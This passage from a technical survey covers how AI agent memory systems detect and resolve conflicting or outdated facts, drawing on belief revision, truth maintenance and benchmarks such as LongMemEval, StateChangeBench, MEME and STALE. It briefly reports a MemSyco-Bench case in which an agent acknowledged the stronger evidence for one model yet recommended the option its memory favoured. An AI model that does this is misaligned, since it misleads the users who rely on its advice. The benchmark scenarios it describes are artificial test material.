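The rule also reports false conflicts when a relation can have several values. Designers can reduce these by sorting records into types. In Agent Memory, a service from the internet company Cloudflare, a newer fact replaces an older one on the same topic, while events such as deployments never conflict. Recognizing that "8080 in production" and "9080 in testing" are compatible requires a finer distinction. *MemConflict* (2026), a benchmark for agent memories, distinguishes between values that hold under different conditions, changes over time, and claims that can't both be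 true.

A language model can recognise that "billing-svc" is the billing service, and it can make more detailed judgments. In *FadeMem* (2026), a similarity search finds related pairs of memories, and a model labels each pair as compatible, as contradictory, or as one memory containing the other. But the model never judges a pair that the search misses, and it may label the same pair differently on another run.

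An agent can ask a person, who may know things that no record contains, such as which copy of billing an engineer meant. But each question interrupts somebody, and the agent has to realise that it should ask. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested agents on conflicts that nothing in their memory could settle. Of the five skills it scored, asking for clarification was the agents' main weakness.

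While the agent waits for a reply, the store needs a way to keep both claims. *MoM* tested this with 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object, nothing showed which was newer or more reliable, and a later check showed which was right. Its own memory marked the location as contested every time and gave the right answer after the check in 97.9% of cases. With a store of unedited records, the model noticed 96.4% of the conflicts but answered correctly after the check in only 57.1% of cases. Graphiti kept both reports valid in 10.7% of cases and answered correctly after the check in 39.3%. An agent that treats a new claim as contested doesn't yet believe it, so it gives up Success until the check arrives. This seems right when the agent has no reason to prefer either report.

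Systems can also combine code and a model to judge conflicts. *LatticeMind* (2026) uses code to find the simple conflicts, prefers the claim with stronger evidence, breaks ties by recency, and uses a model only for what remains. This makes most decisions repeatable, though recency can mislead if it means the order in which claims arrived.

### Mem0 removes the judge from its write step

The agent memory that *Mem0* (2025) introduced originally used a model as judge. An independent overview of the code, also titled *Mem0*, lists the steps. One model call extracts facts from the conversation. For each fact, the program fetches the five most similar memories. A second call shows the model the new facts beside these memories, and the model chooses an action for each:

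| Action | Effect on the store | Closest operation in belief revision |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Creates a memory | Expansion |
| Update | Rewrites an existing memory | Revision |
| Delete | Removes a memory | Contraction |
| No change | Leaves the store as it was | None, because the agent already has the fact or rejects it |

On 10 June, the model would probably change "port 8000" to "port 8080" if the March record was among the five records. Mem0 uses the same "update" whether the world has changed or the old record was a mistake. A wrong "delete" removes a true record.

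The current version uses a single call that extracts facts and only adds them, according to Mem0's guide for developers. Mem0's *Add Memories* confirms that the program overwrites nothing. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both cities. Mem0's *Platform* gives the sensible reason that some facts only seem contradictory and in fact complement each other. Since May 2026, the program has also extracted when an event happened and whether it is still going on, so that searches can separate current facts from past ones (Mem0, 2026).

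The redesign raised Mem0's score on LongMemEval from 67.8% to 93.4%, and adding dates raised it to 94.4%. Mem0 also added keyword and name matching to its search and began storing facts that the agent itself states, so these gains don't show that a memory works better without a judge. The largest gain it reports on LongMemEval, 53.6 points, was on questions about what the assistant had said.

Mem0 has thus become an append-only memory, and the search and the answering model have to deal with each conflict afresh for every question.

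### How rationally models revise

*AGM-Bench*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tests whether models themselves obey the postulates. It gave seven leading models 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios of controlled difficulty. The tests cover Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality, Preservation and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Preservation here means that unrelated beliefs stay unchanged, which is close to Relevance.

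All seven models had high rates of Success and Consistency but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. In the port example, such a model would accept 8080 and drop 8000, but might also change its beliefs about log retention. A high rate of Success can also be a drawback, because such a model will accept the false ticket about port 6666.

Models had more trouble with sequences of revisions. They kept information that a later message had retracted, and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better at single revisions, but their performance fell faster over a sequence. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may do better. The results still support giving the model a narrower task, such as comparing two records, and using code to manage the rest of the store.

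### FactConsolidation: finding the candidates and picking the newest

FactConsolidation, a task in the MemoryAgentBench benchmark, makes it easy to decide which of two conflicting facts to keep. The memory is a list of numbered statements, and the prompt says that higher numbers are newer. The lists range from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. Poikarayil and colleagues counted 455 statements in the shortest, where 74 of the 100 questions concern a fact with one older, conflicting version. Questions require either one fact (single-hop) or a chain of facts (multi-hop). An answer is scored as correct if it contains the expected text, which causes some errors. For example, the outdated answer "rugby union" is accepted because it contains the new value, "rugby".

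Published systems do badly on the longest history. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) lists results for 20 of them. The best memory system answered 54% of single-hop questions correctly, while Mem0 answered 18% and Zep 7%. None of the 20 scored above 7% on multi-hop questions.

In Reddy and Challaram's pipeline, a keyword search fetches ten statements, and a model lists every one that matches the question's subject and relation, without choosing between them. Code then returns the value with the highest number. They first published the paper as *Don't ask the LLM to track freshness*, and the results seemed to support that advice. On the longest history, single-hop accuracy was 82% with GPT-4o-mini and 93% with GPT-4o. On multi-hop questions, where the pipeline repeats this process for each link in the chain, accuracy was 27% and 41%.

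The original comparison had a confound, however. Compared with a model that answered directly from the same ten statements, the pipeline had a different task, prompt, output format and temperature (a setting for randomness), as well as code to pick the winner. A later test separated out the last of these by letting a model pick from the extracted list:

| Method, with GPT-4o-mini | Average over four lengths | Longest history |
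|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| Model lists matches, model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists matches, code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Code added only 2.0 points on average and nothing on the longest history, so the model can usually track freshness once it has a clean list. Most of the gain came from the other changes, though the experiment can't separate their effects. Code still has the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same list, and it was more accurate on the 205 questions where the list had at least two candidates (95.6%, versus 89.8% for the model).

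The pipeline also relies on a model to detect conflicts, because the model decides which statements concern the same fact. In a check of about 30 wrong answers, roughly half came from matching the wrong subject or misjudging the relation.

On LongMemEval, the pipeline correctly answered 26 of 45 questions about changed facts, while direct answering got 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One question the pipeline missed asked for the previous value, which a rule that always returns the newest value can't supply.

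### Four ways to pick a winner

Wang's proposal, TOKI, finds conflicts with a rule on keys and valid periods, then picks the winner by one of four strategies found in production systems. Each strategy reads the store and then writes to it, so another agent may change the store in between. Databases control this with isolation levels, which determine how far transactions that run at the same time can affect each other:

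- Under read committed, a transaction reads only finished writes, but a value may change between two reads.
- Under snapshot isolation, a transaction reads the store as it was at the start, and the database rejects its write if another transaction has changed the same row since then.
- Under serializable isolation, the result must match some order in which the transactions ran one after another.

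| Strategy | How it picks | Level in TOKI | Fault that this level allows, or that a weaker one would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | The later record | Read committed | One write silently replaces another |
| Evidence-weighted | The record with higher confidence | Snapshot isolation | Two transactions write different rows that no longer fit together |
| Await confirmation | A person or outside system replies | Read committed, with a logged reply | The agent writes before the reply arrives |
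| Per-rule policy | A stored policy, such as "the deployment log outranks tickets" | Serializable for the policy table | Somebody adds a policy halfway through the decision |

The next example, which uses invented confidences, shows why the evidence-weighted strategy needs more than read committed isolation. The store lists the port as 8000 with confidence 0.6. Agent A reads 8080 in the deployment log (0.9), and agent B reads 6666 in a ticket (0.7).

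| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Port in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 8000 (0.6) | | 8000 |
| 2 | | Reads 8000 (0.6) | 8000 |
| 3 | Finds that 8080 wins and writes it | | 8080 |
| 4 | | Finds that 6666 wins and writes it | 6666 |

If the agents had worked one after the other, the stored value would have been 8080 in either order. Instead, B compared its value with a record that A had already replaced. Both agents applied the strategy correctly to what they had read, so a test of either revision alone would find nothing wrong. The AGM postulates don't cover this case because they assume that revisions happen one at a time. Under snapshot isolation, the database rejects B's write at step 4. B then retries, compares 0.7 with 0.9, and leaves 8080 in place.

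Snapshot isolation doesn't help when the two transactions write to different rows. Suppose a background job reads the records for billing's port, picks 8080 and saves it as a ready-made answer. Meanwhile, another agent lowers the confidence of the 8080 record enough that 8000 should win. Neither overwrites the other's row, so the database accepts both writes, and the saved answer no longer matches the evidence. Wang calls this belief-drift skew and prevents it by requiring serializable isolation for all the records under one key.

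### A logged verdict is repeatable, but may be wrong

Wang describes two more faults. In audit erasure, the store loses track of the fact that a decision overwrote. TOKI prevents this by writing an extra audit row, with the sources of both facts, for every conflict it resolves. In replay inconsistency, a model judges the same conflict twice and picks different winners. If it picks 8080 with probability *p*, two independent calls disagree with probability

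2*p*(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.9, this is 18%. TOKI therefore logs each verdict under a key that contains the records the model read, the prompt, the model version and the other settings. A later call with the same key returns the logged verdict instead of querying the model again. In 245 repeated judgements, TOKI's verdicts were always consistent, while versions without the log gave inconsistent verdicts 17–20% of the time on average. Wang also proves that a system whose judge can vary this way needs such a log, or an equivalent, to rule out the fault.

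Logging the first verdict doesn't make it more accurate. If 8080 is correct and *p* = 0.9, there is a 10% chance that the first call picks 8000, and the log repeats that mistake every time. Without the log, a second call would probably have corrected it, but a consistent error is easier to trace and repair than an intermittent one.

A new prompt or model version also creates a new key, and so a new verdict. Wang measured how often verdicts change, using judges that graded answers against a reference. For answers that were only partly right, changing the prompt and temperature altered 51–85% of the verdicts, depending on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the prompt alone accounted for 42 of the 46 unstable verdicts. For paraphrased answers, only 7% of verdicts changed. These judges graded answers instead of comparing stored facts, but verdicts on unclear conflicts may well be just as sensitive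 to the prompt.

### Eight systems compared

Wang checked eight systems for the three faults. MIRIX is another agent memory, and WorldDB is a database that resolves conflicts with fixed code. A dash means the fault doesn't apply or the comparison includes no verdict.

| System | Different verdict on replay | Belief-drift skew | Audit erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, older version | – | – | Yes |
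| Mem0, newer version | Yes | Yes by design, no when run | Yes |
| Graphiti | Yes | – | Yes |
| Letta | – | Yes | Yes |
| Zep | – | Yes | Yes |
| MIRIX | Yes | Yes | – |
| WorldDB | No | No | No |
| TOKI | No | No | No |

Wang defined the three faults and also built TOKI, the only system designed to avoid all three, so its favourable result isn't surprising. Many verdicts come from a transcription of each system's published logic. Of 15 checks against real code or services, six gave no verdict, and the WorldDB row is based only on the WorldDB paper.

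The results for Mem0 look doubtful. The comparison treats the older version as having no model that judges conflicts, although Mem0 describes a model call that does this. The comparison also attributes the newer version's replay fault to a model that reranks search results, but Mem0 now leaves reranking off by default on its hosted service.

A system can fail on audit erasure even if it keeps the old fact. Graphiti and the newer Mem0 both keep it, but they fail because no record links it to the fact that replaced it.

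The comparison doesn't show that TOKI gives better answers. In three tests with 50 questions each from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, TOKI answered 2–6% correctly. Mem0, Graphiti and Zep answered 6%, 12% and 4%, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

### Keeping several values with probabilities

A memory could also avoid picking a winner. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an online service that times out several times. An agent that stores "the service has failed" stops calling it, and so never discovers that the service was only limiting requests for a while. Their system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations, each with its own probability. An observation that supports an explanation with strength Δ raises its probability from *p* to

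*p*′ = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

Searches return the candidates with their probabilities, so the model can see the alternatives.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, BeliefMem completed 58.7% of the tasks, while the best rival memory completed 54.0%. When the researchers planted false conclusions, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stores one conclusion per entry. Neither result separately measures how well BeliefMem handles facts that have changed, such as a port number.

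BeliefMem still needs a test for conflict, and it uses a rule based on keys, which treats two different values for the same attribute as contradictory. Ana's Spanish and Dutch would therefore conflict here too. When an observation supports one value, the program cuts the probability of each of the others to 0.25.

Under this rule, the value in the latest observation always ranks first, though the paper doesn't spell this out. New values start between 0.7 and 0.9, so no stored value ever falls below 0.25, and any support lifts a value above that. If 8000 has reached 0.99 after many confirmations, the false ticket still cuts it to 0.25 and adds 6666 at 0.7 or more. However, the model can still see the older value and choose it.

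Whether BeliefMem satisfies Success and Consistency depends on how its probabilities become beliefs. If the agent believes the top-ranked value for each key, both hold for single-valued facts, but Success also applies to the false ticket. If the agent instead believes everything with a probability above 0.6, Consistency can fail. One timeout can support both "the service has failed" and "the service is limiting requests", each starting at 0.7 or more, so the agent believes two rival explanations.

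Making the probabilities of rival values add up to 1 would prevent that clash, but a threshold can still lead to contradictions when the agent has many beliefs. If it holds 100 independent facts at 0.95 each, the chance that all are true is about 0.6%. The agent should then believe that at least one of them is false, which contradicts the 100 beliefs taken together.

The agent could keep only the probabilities instead of all-or-nothing beliefs. Success would then require evidence for port 8080 to raise its probability. BeliefMem meets this requirement until the probability reaches 0.99. Consistency would require the probabilities of rival ports to sum to at most 1. BeliefMem doesn't enforce this, and Liao and colleagues describe its numbers as confidence scores for ranking, not calibrated probabilities.

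## Stored conclusions that depend on changed facts

Even perfect conflict detection would leave "the health check should call port 8000" in the store, because no message from June contradicts it. The agent would keep sending health checks to a port where nothing answers.

### Why a belief set may drop the advice and a store keeps it

Write *r* for "billing runs on port 8000" and *h* for "the health check should call port 8000". Any closed belief set that contains *r* also contains *h* → *r* ("if the health check should call 8000, billing runs on 8000"), because *r* alone implies it. Once the agent gives up *r*, it can't keep both *h* and *h* → *r*, since together they bring *r* back. The AGM postulates let the agent drop either one, and the entrenchment ordering settles which:

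*h* survives the loss of *r* if and only if *r* ∨ *h* is more entrenched than *h* → *r*.

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) uses an example from Gärdenfors about a man called Oscar who wears a hat in the rain. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat, an agent that gives up the belief "it is raining" should also give up "Oscar is wearing his hat". If Oscar wears the hat in any weather, the agent should keep the second belief. The agent holds the same set of beliefs in both cases, and the cases differ only in how those beliefs are ordered.

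A store of separate records usually lacks *h* → *r*, so it keeps *h* when it gives up *r*, as Relevance requires. If the agent had instead recorded *r* and the rule "the health check should call whatever port billing runs on", but not *h* itself, then replacing *r* with a record of the new port would also have updated the advice.

Deriving conclusions on demand is the simplest remedy, and it is probably the right one for a health check. It works less well for conclusions that take a long time to reach, such as a diagnosis that required an hour of reading logs. The same is true when a language model reaches a conclusion without stating a rule that the agent could store, as often happens. In both cases, the agent can store the conclusion together with its reasons.

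### Doyle's justifications

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) presents a program that does this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such systems as important in the early development of belief revision. Each statement is a node, and each reason for believing a statement is a justification of the form (*I*, *O*, *c*). A justification supports the node *c* if every node in the "inlist" *I* is in (believed) and every node in the "outlist" *O* is out (not believed). The outlist lets an agent believe something until it learns otherwise.

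In March, the agent could have recorded three justifications:

- ({}, {}, *F*), where *F* is "the March file lists port 8000". Both lists are empty, so *F* is a premise.
- ({*F*}, {*N*}, *P*), where *P* is "billing runs on port 8000" and *N* is "a newer report gives another port".
- ({*P*}, {}, *H*), where *H* is "the health check should call port 8000".

On 10 June the agent adds *N* as a premise. The second justification fails, so *P* goes out. The third then fails, so *H* goes out, although the message contained nothing about the health check.

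Suppose the agent also knows *X*, the fact that a proxy (a program that passes requests on) listens on port 8000 and forwards requests to billing wherever billing runs. The agent records ({*X*}, {}, *H*) as a second reason for the advice.

| Node | March | After 10 June | After 10 June, with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F*: the March file lists port 8000 | In | In | In |
| *N*: a newer report gives another port | Out | In | In |
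| *X*: a proxy on port 8000 forwards requests to billing | Out | Out | In |
| *P*: billing runs on port 8000 | In | Out | Out |
| *H*: the health check should call port 8000 | In | Out | In |

"Out" means only that the agent has no valid reason to believe the statement. To conclude "call port 8080", the agent has to make a new inference and record its justification.

Doyle also requires every node that is in to have a noncircular argument from premises. Suppose the agent rereads its own note about the health check, treats it as evidence for the port, and records the justification ({*H*}, {}, *P*). Without Doyle's requirement, and with no proxy, *P* and *H* could go on supporting each other after June. An agent that consults its own notes could easily create such loops.

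The program has no access to what the nodes mean, so somebody has to link *N* to the old port or declare that "8000" and "8080" together form a contradiction. If a contradiction is declared, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking traces it to its underlying assumptions and retracts one of them. Truth maintenance therefore still depends on something outside it to identify conflicts before it can resolve them.

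### De Kleer's assumption sets

Doyle's program works with one set of beliefs at a time, which makes it hard to compare two possibilities or return to an earlier state. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) avoids this by labelling each node with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. A node holds if the agent currently makes all the assumptions in at least one of these sets.

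The port example needs three assumptions: *A*, that the March file is right about the current port; *B*, that the proxy is running; and *D*, that the June message is right.

| Node | Label | Under {*A*, *B*} | Under {*D*} | Under {*B*, *D*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing runs on port 8000 | {*A*} | Holds | Doesn't hold | Doesn't hold |
| Billing runs on port 8080 | {*D*} | Doesn't hold | Holds | Holds |
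| The health check should call port 8000 | {*A*}, {*B*} | Holds | Doesn't hold | Holds |

Without the proxy, the label of the advice would be {*A*} alone. The one-port rule makes *A* and *D* incompatible, so the system records {*A*, *D*} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that the agent must not make together. The system doesn't determine which of the two to drop.

If the June message turns out to be a mistake, the agent replaces *D* with *A*, and the old port and the advice return without any new reasoning, as C2 requires in such a case. But *n* assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ combinations, and de Kleer notes that the method suits tasks that need many solutions better than tasks that need one. Doyle's version would be enough for an agent that mostly needs the current port.

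### Whether a store should keep reasons

Both systems fit what philosophers call a foundations account of belief, in which an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. On a coherence account, such as AGM, the agent need not track where a belief came from and may keep it as long as it fits with the others. In his 1990 essay *The dynamics of belief systems*, Gärdenfors argued that the burden of keeping track of reasons far outweighs the benefit, because people seldom withdraw the justification for a belief. He and the philosopher Gilbert Harman also pointed to experiments in which people forgot their reasons and kept beliefs whose evidence had been discredited.

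Doyle replies that a useful program needn't share human habits. He also replies that AGM needs an entrenchment ordering, and if this ordering really contains the information in the reasons, keeping it up to date must take about as much computation as maintaining the reasons themselves. The time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved when no justification uses an outlist, but it can grow exponentially when some do.

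Gärdenfors also hoped to derive reasons from the ordering, by treating one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first would remove the second. This test fails when a belief has two independent reasons. If the proxy is running, giving up the belief about the port leaves the advice in place, so the port would not count as a reason for the advice, and neither would the proxy.

Doyle's argument about the burden of recording reasons is stronger than Harman's for an agent's store, because facts about ports, schedules and software versions are withdrawn all the time, and a few record numbers beside a conclusion take up almost no space. Harman's principle that one may keep a belief until there is a reason against it deserves more weight. Claude Code deletes old transcripts but keeps the notes based on them, and an agent that dropped every note whose source had expired would soon know very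 little. The store therefore has to distinguish a refuted premise from evidence that is no longer available. Doyle shows that justifications can express Harman's principle too, with a reason such as ({}, {"*H* has been challenged"}, *H*), which supports *H* as long as it hasn't been challenged. An agent that records reasons also doesn't have to act on them every time.

### StateGraph looks for the reasons afterwards

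Most agents never recorded their reasons. StateGraph, the memory system that Wang and colleagues built, tries to recover them from past conversations. It first marks the facts that a new message replaces directly. It then collects pairs of stored statements that might depend on each other, using six kinds of clue:

- they concern the same person, thing or task;
- the agent inferred one from the other in an earlier turn;
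- a tool used one as input and produced the other;
- the agent committed to a plan because of one of them;
- they apply to the same limited period;
- the text contains words such as "because", "since" or "so we can".

A model determines the direction of each link and then assesses a counterfactual. For the port, it would assess whether the health check advice would still hold if "billing runs on port 8000" were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. If the advice fails, the link is strict. If the port contributes to the advice but its loss leaves the matter open, or other support is enough, the link is weak. If the port makes no difference, the two statements share only a topic and the system drops the link.

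When a fact no longer holds, code follows the links from it to the conclusions that depend on it. A strictly dependent conclusion becomes stale or due for recomputation unless a model finds independent support for it. A weakly dependent conclusion becomes uncertain if it has no other support. The change spreads further only through strict links.

This rule is weaker than Doyle's when both reasons fail one after the other. If the system knew about the proxy when it graded the links, both links to the advice are weak, and the advice correctly survives the move to port 8080. But if somebody later removes the proxy, the advice only becomes uncertain, even though nothing supports it any more. Conclusions drawn from the advice don't change unless the system grades the links again.

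Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases. In one case, a user gives a delivery address, a courier label uses that address, a delivery estimate of Thursday depends on the label's route, and a queued email announces the Thursday delivery. When the user changes the address, the label, the estimate and the email should all become stale, at depths 1, 2 and 3, while an unrelated gift note should stay current. Ten cases have no dependent statements, and 17 include features that could lead to errors, such as a conclusion with a second source of support.

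The main score, Impact-F1, counts correct invalidations of dependent statements (TP), wrong ones (FP) and missed ones (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

| Memory | F1, depth 1 | F1, depth 2 | F1, depth 3 or more | Wrongly invalidated | Wrongly kept | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 20.8 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 31.4% | 73.5% | 3,500 |
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 17.2% | 44.1% | 34,400 |
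| Graphiti | 67.4 | 50.3 | 34.6 | 15.6% | 40.8% | 40,600 |
| Whole history in the context | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 12.1% | 33.8% | 6,000 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 10.6% | 29.6% | 90,600 |
| CUPMem with added propagation | 79.2 | 70.4 | 61.7 | 7.9% | 18.4% | 104,000 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 5.2% | 10.8% | 12,500 |

CUPMem, the memory system introduced in the same paper as STALE, is StateGraph's strongest rival, but Wang and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of it. StateGraph leads it by 6.9 points at depth 1 and by 26.0 at depth 3 or more, using about a seventh of the tokens. The lead at depth 1 amounts to roughly one statement per run, because the 15 cases there contain only 15 statements to invalidate. The lead at depth 3 or more amounts to about eight statements out of 30, which is harder to attribute to chance.

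Wang and colleagues also wrote the cases, although they report that the writers worked from a specification without seeing the method. They ran no significance tests and didn't record how many runs they had pooled. Every system used DeepSeek-v4-Flash with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. This may have especially hurt the whole-history baseline, because such reasoning helps with tracing a chain of consequences. On STALE, a benchmark made by others, StateGraph answered 52.0% of the questions correctly and CUPMem 51.7%, so the large lead did not carry over to answers there.

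Removing the counterfactual question from StateGraph raised the share of wrongly invalidated statements from 5.2% to 19.0%. When the system marked everything it reached as stale, that share rose to 25.0%, while the share of wrongly kept statements fell only from 10.8% to 9.5%. Removing propagation lowered F1 at depth 3 or more from 75.1 to 17.9, but F1 at depth 1 was still 71.2. A model that compares the new message with the old records evidently catches many one-step consequences without propagation.

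This helps to explain how StateGraph scored 75.1 on the deepest chains even though it proposed only 62.5% of the dependencies that the annotators had marked. If it found each link independently at that rate, it would find all the links in a chain of three only 24% of the time. Some of the missed links lead to statements that should stay current anyway, so missing them does not lower the score. People also found the links hard to classify. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.56 on the type of dependency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

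### MEME: when the user states the dependency

In the *MEME* benchmark (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026), the user states which facts depend on others, so the memory system doesn't have to infer this. Two of the six tasks test these dependencies. In a Cascade question, the user has given a rule, such as which medication to take if a health condition changes, and the system must work out the new value after the change. In an Absence question, the user has said that a fact would change if something else happened, such as a house move, but not what it would change to. After the move, the correct answer is that the fact is uncertain. The other four tasks cover exact recall, combining facts, listing past values and deletion.

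The 100 test conversations average about 35,000 tokens, most of them filler. A system gets credit for a Cascade or Absence question only if it also answered correctly before the change. GPT-4.1-mini ran all six memory systems in the main test:

| System | Cascade | Absence | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 2% | 0% | $0.04 |
| Embedding search | 4% | 0% | $0.03 |
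| Mem0 | 3% | 0% | $0.11 |
| Graphiti | 2% | 1% | $0.56 |
| MD-flat (one text file that a model edits) | 5% | 5% | $0.06 |
| Karpathy Wiki (articles compiled from daily logs) | 1% | 2% | $1.39 |
| No memory system, whole conversation in the context | 3% | 4% | $0.16 |

Memory is only part of the problem, since the model in the last row also failed with the whole conversation as input. With the same input, the newer Sonnet 4.6 did better on Absence (35%) but hardly better on Cascade (5%). Most systems shared a prompt that asked only for the value, which may have discouraged answers such as "uncertain".

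Jung and colleagues found that most systems had stored both the rule and the change. In one traced case, Graphiti's search returned the rule and the old value but ranked the change too low. Embedding search and Mem0 retrieved the change, but the model still gave the old value. With a prompt to find the rule and check whether its source had changed before answering, embedding search's accuracy rose to 34% on Cascade and 41% on Absence. But this prompt gives the model the method that the test is meant to measure, and it cut accuracy on exact recall from 95% to 55%.

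The best result came from using Claude Opus 4.7 to maintain the single text file, which scored 32% on Cascade and 59% on Absence on a subset of 20 conversations. Opus wrote each dependent fact with a note of what it depended on. When a change arrived, it looked for these notes and wrote the new value into the file, so the later search only had to find one plain sentence. This is close to truth maintenance in prose. Using Opus cost about $4.54 per conversation, roughly 70 times as much as using GPT-4.1-mini for the same memory, and accuracy on exact recall fell from 95% to 60%. When given only the relevant facts, the model that answered the questions scored 60% on Cascade and 81% on Absence, so even a perfect memory would have left errors.

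The same Opus model did not help Mem0 or Graphiti, whose Cascade scores stayed at 3% or below. Both systems break text into short facts and lose the words that state the condition. The record format must therefore be able to store dependencies.

Graphiti and Mem0 score far better on StateChangeBench than on MEME. StateChangeBench tests whether a system can identify statements that have lost their support, while MEME tests whether it can answer correctly after searching a long conversation. A high score on StateChangeBench doesn't imply a high score on MEME.

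### Exact propagation over guessed links

When the justifications are recorded and contain no loops, there is exactly one correct labelling, and ordinary code can compute it by propagation. The nodes can be ordered so that each one comes after every node in its own justifications. The first node's status then depends on no other node, and each later status follows from earlier ones. Loops can allow more than one labelling, or none. "Believe 8000 unless you believe 8080", together with the reverse, allows two. A node whose only valid reason would be that the node itself is out allows none, because the reason puts the node in if it is out and fails if it is in.

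The guarantee covers the recorded links, not the real ones, and mistakes in recording them lead to errors in both directions:

| Mistake in the record | Effect on the health check advice |
|---|---|
| The link to the port is missing | The agent keeps bad advice after the move |
| The store lists a proxy that doesn't exist | The agent keeps bad advice after the move |
| The link to the proxy is missing | The agent withdraws good advice after the move |
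| The store links the advice to an unrelated fact | The agent withdraws good advice when that fact changes |

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few missing dependencies can prevent an agent's first edit from fixing every outdated item. A model indexed the dependencies in six invented workspaces, three times each, and found 414 of 426 (97%). StateGraph found only 62.5%, and the difference is probably because the invented workspaces had written maintenance rules. In five workspaces the index was complete, and agents that edited only the affected items made no errors in any trial. In the sixth, the model missed the same four dependencies every time. As a result, two of the twelve items were out of date but outside the region that the agent could edit first.

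A complete record also makes it possible to block a subtler error. An agent may fail to correct the port and then change a correct health check to match the wrong port. The health check then passes a test of whether it agrees with the recorded port. Lin and colleagues replayed 130 edits proposed by DeepSeek Flash. Accepting all of them damaged correct items in 13 cases, and testing each item against its immediate premises still allowed damage in five. Accepting an item only if everything it depended on had also passed caused no damage, though some correct updates had to wait. Lin and colleagues prove that this rule always prevents such damage when the dependencies are complete and the tests are reliable.

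The best time to record a dependency is when the agent draws the conclusion, because the premises are then in its context. Kumiho's "depends on" links could be used to record them. The model may still omit a premise that it used or list one that it didn't, so this requirement, too, won't be met every time, but the agent avoids having to reconstruct its reasons months later. When a link is doubtful, the agent can decide what to do by comparing the consequences of each error. An agent that wrongly withdraws the health check advice has to reread a configuration file, while one that wrongly keeps it may miss an outage, so it should withdraw the advice even on a weak suspicion. If a diagnosis took an hour to reach, the agent should mark it as uncertain and check the changed premise before withdrawing it.

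## How superseded facts return to an agent's reasoning

An agent can mark the record of port 8000 as superseded, withdraw the health check advice, and still call port 8000 a week later. The old fact may remain in the search results beside the new one, in the wording of a question, in a report the agent once wrote, in a saved shortcut or in a backup. A defence against one of these often doesn't protect against the others.

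### The search returns both versions

When Poikarayil and colleagues put an obsolete statement beside the current one, 41 of Qwen2.5's 74 correct answers changed to the obsolete value, as did nine of Qwen3's correct answers.

The experimenters also varied how much text Qwen2.5 received. A keyword search ranked the 455 statements, and the program added the best matches until it reached a fixed token budget.

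| Budget | Statements, on average | All 100 questions | 74 changed facts | 26 unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 tokens | 17 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

With a history of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% at a budget of 64 tokens to 58% at 512. The latest statement was in the context every time and, for the changed facts, so was the obsolete one, so the decline can't come from the old version being added as the budget grows. More surrounding text apparently makes it harder for the model to choose between the two versions. Designers often retrieve more records to be sure of including the right one, but here that made the answers worse.

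The obsolete values had an advantage because they often match what the model learned in training. When given no statements, Qwen2.5 correctly answered 19 of the 26 questions about unchanged facts and none of the other 74. Nobody tested the reverse order, with the true value last, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from familiarity.

Letting the model decline to answer only partly solves the problem. Under an earlier prompt that encouraged "unknown", Qwen2.5 gave the obsolete value for 27 of the 74 changed facts instead of 41. But it also declined to answer 34 of the 74 questions when the context contained no obsolete statement.

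An agent can also follow an old record after noticing the newer evidence. In one *MemSyco-Bench* case, the evidence favoured a model named Boreal for documents full of financial figures. The agent acknowledged Boreal's better numbers but still recommended Atlas, the choice its memory supported.

### The question assumes the old fact

If a colleague writes, "Since billing is on 8000, please draft a firewall rule for it", the old port enters the agent's context regardless of what the memory store contains. Chao and colleagues included requests of this kind in STALE, a set of 400 invented scenarios, each placed within about 150,000 tokens of conversation. Every scenario contains an implicit conflict, which must be inferred because no message denies the old fact.

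In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The port and the health check advice are related in the second way.

Each scenario has three queries. For the cyclist, the first is a direct question about whether the user still commutes by bike. The second is a loaded request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request for a commute plan for the week that mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The table gives the percentage of good responses in that order.

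| System | Same attribute | Different attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
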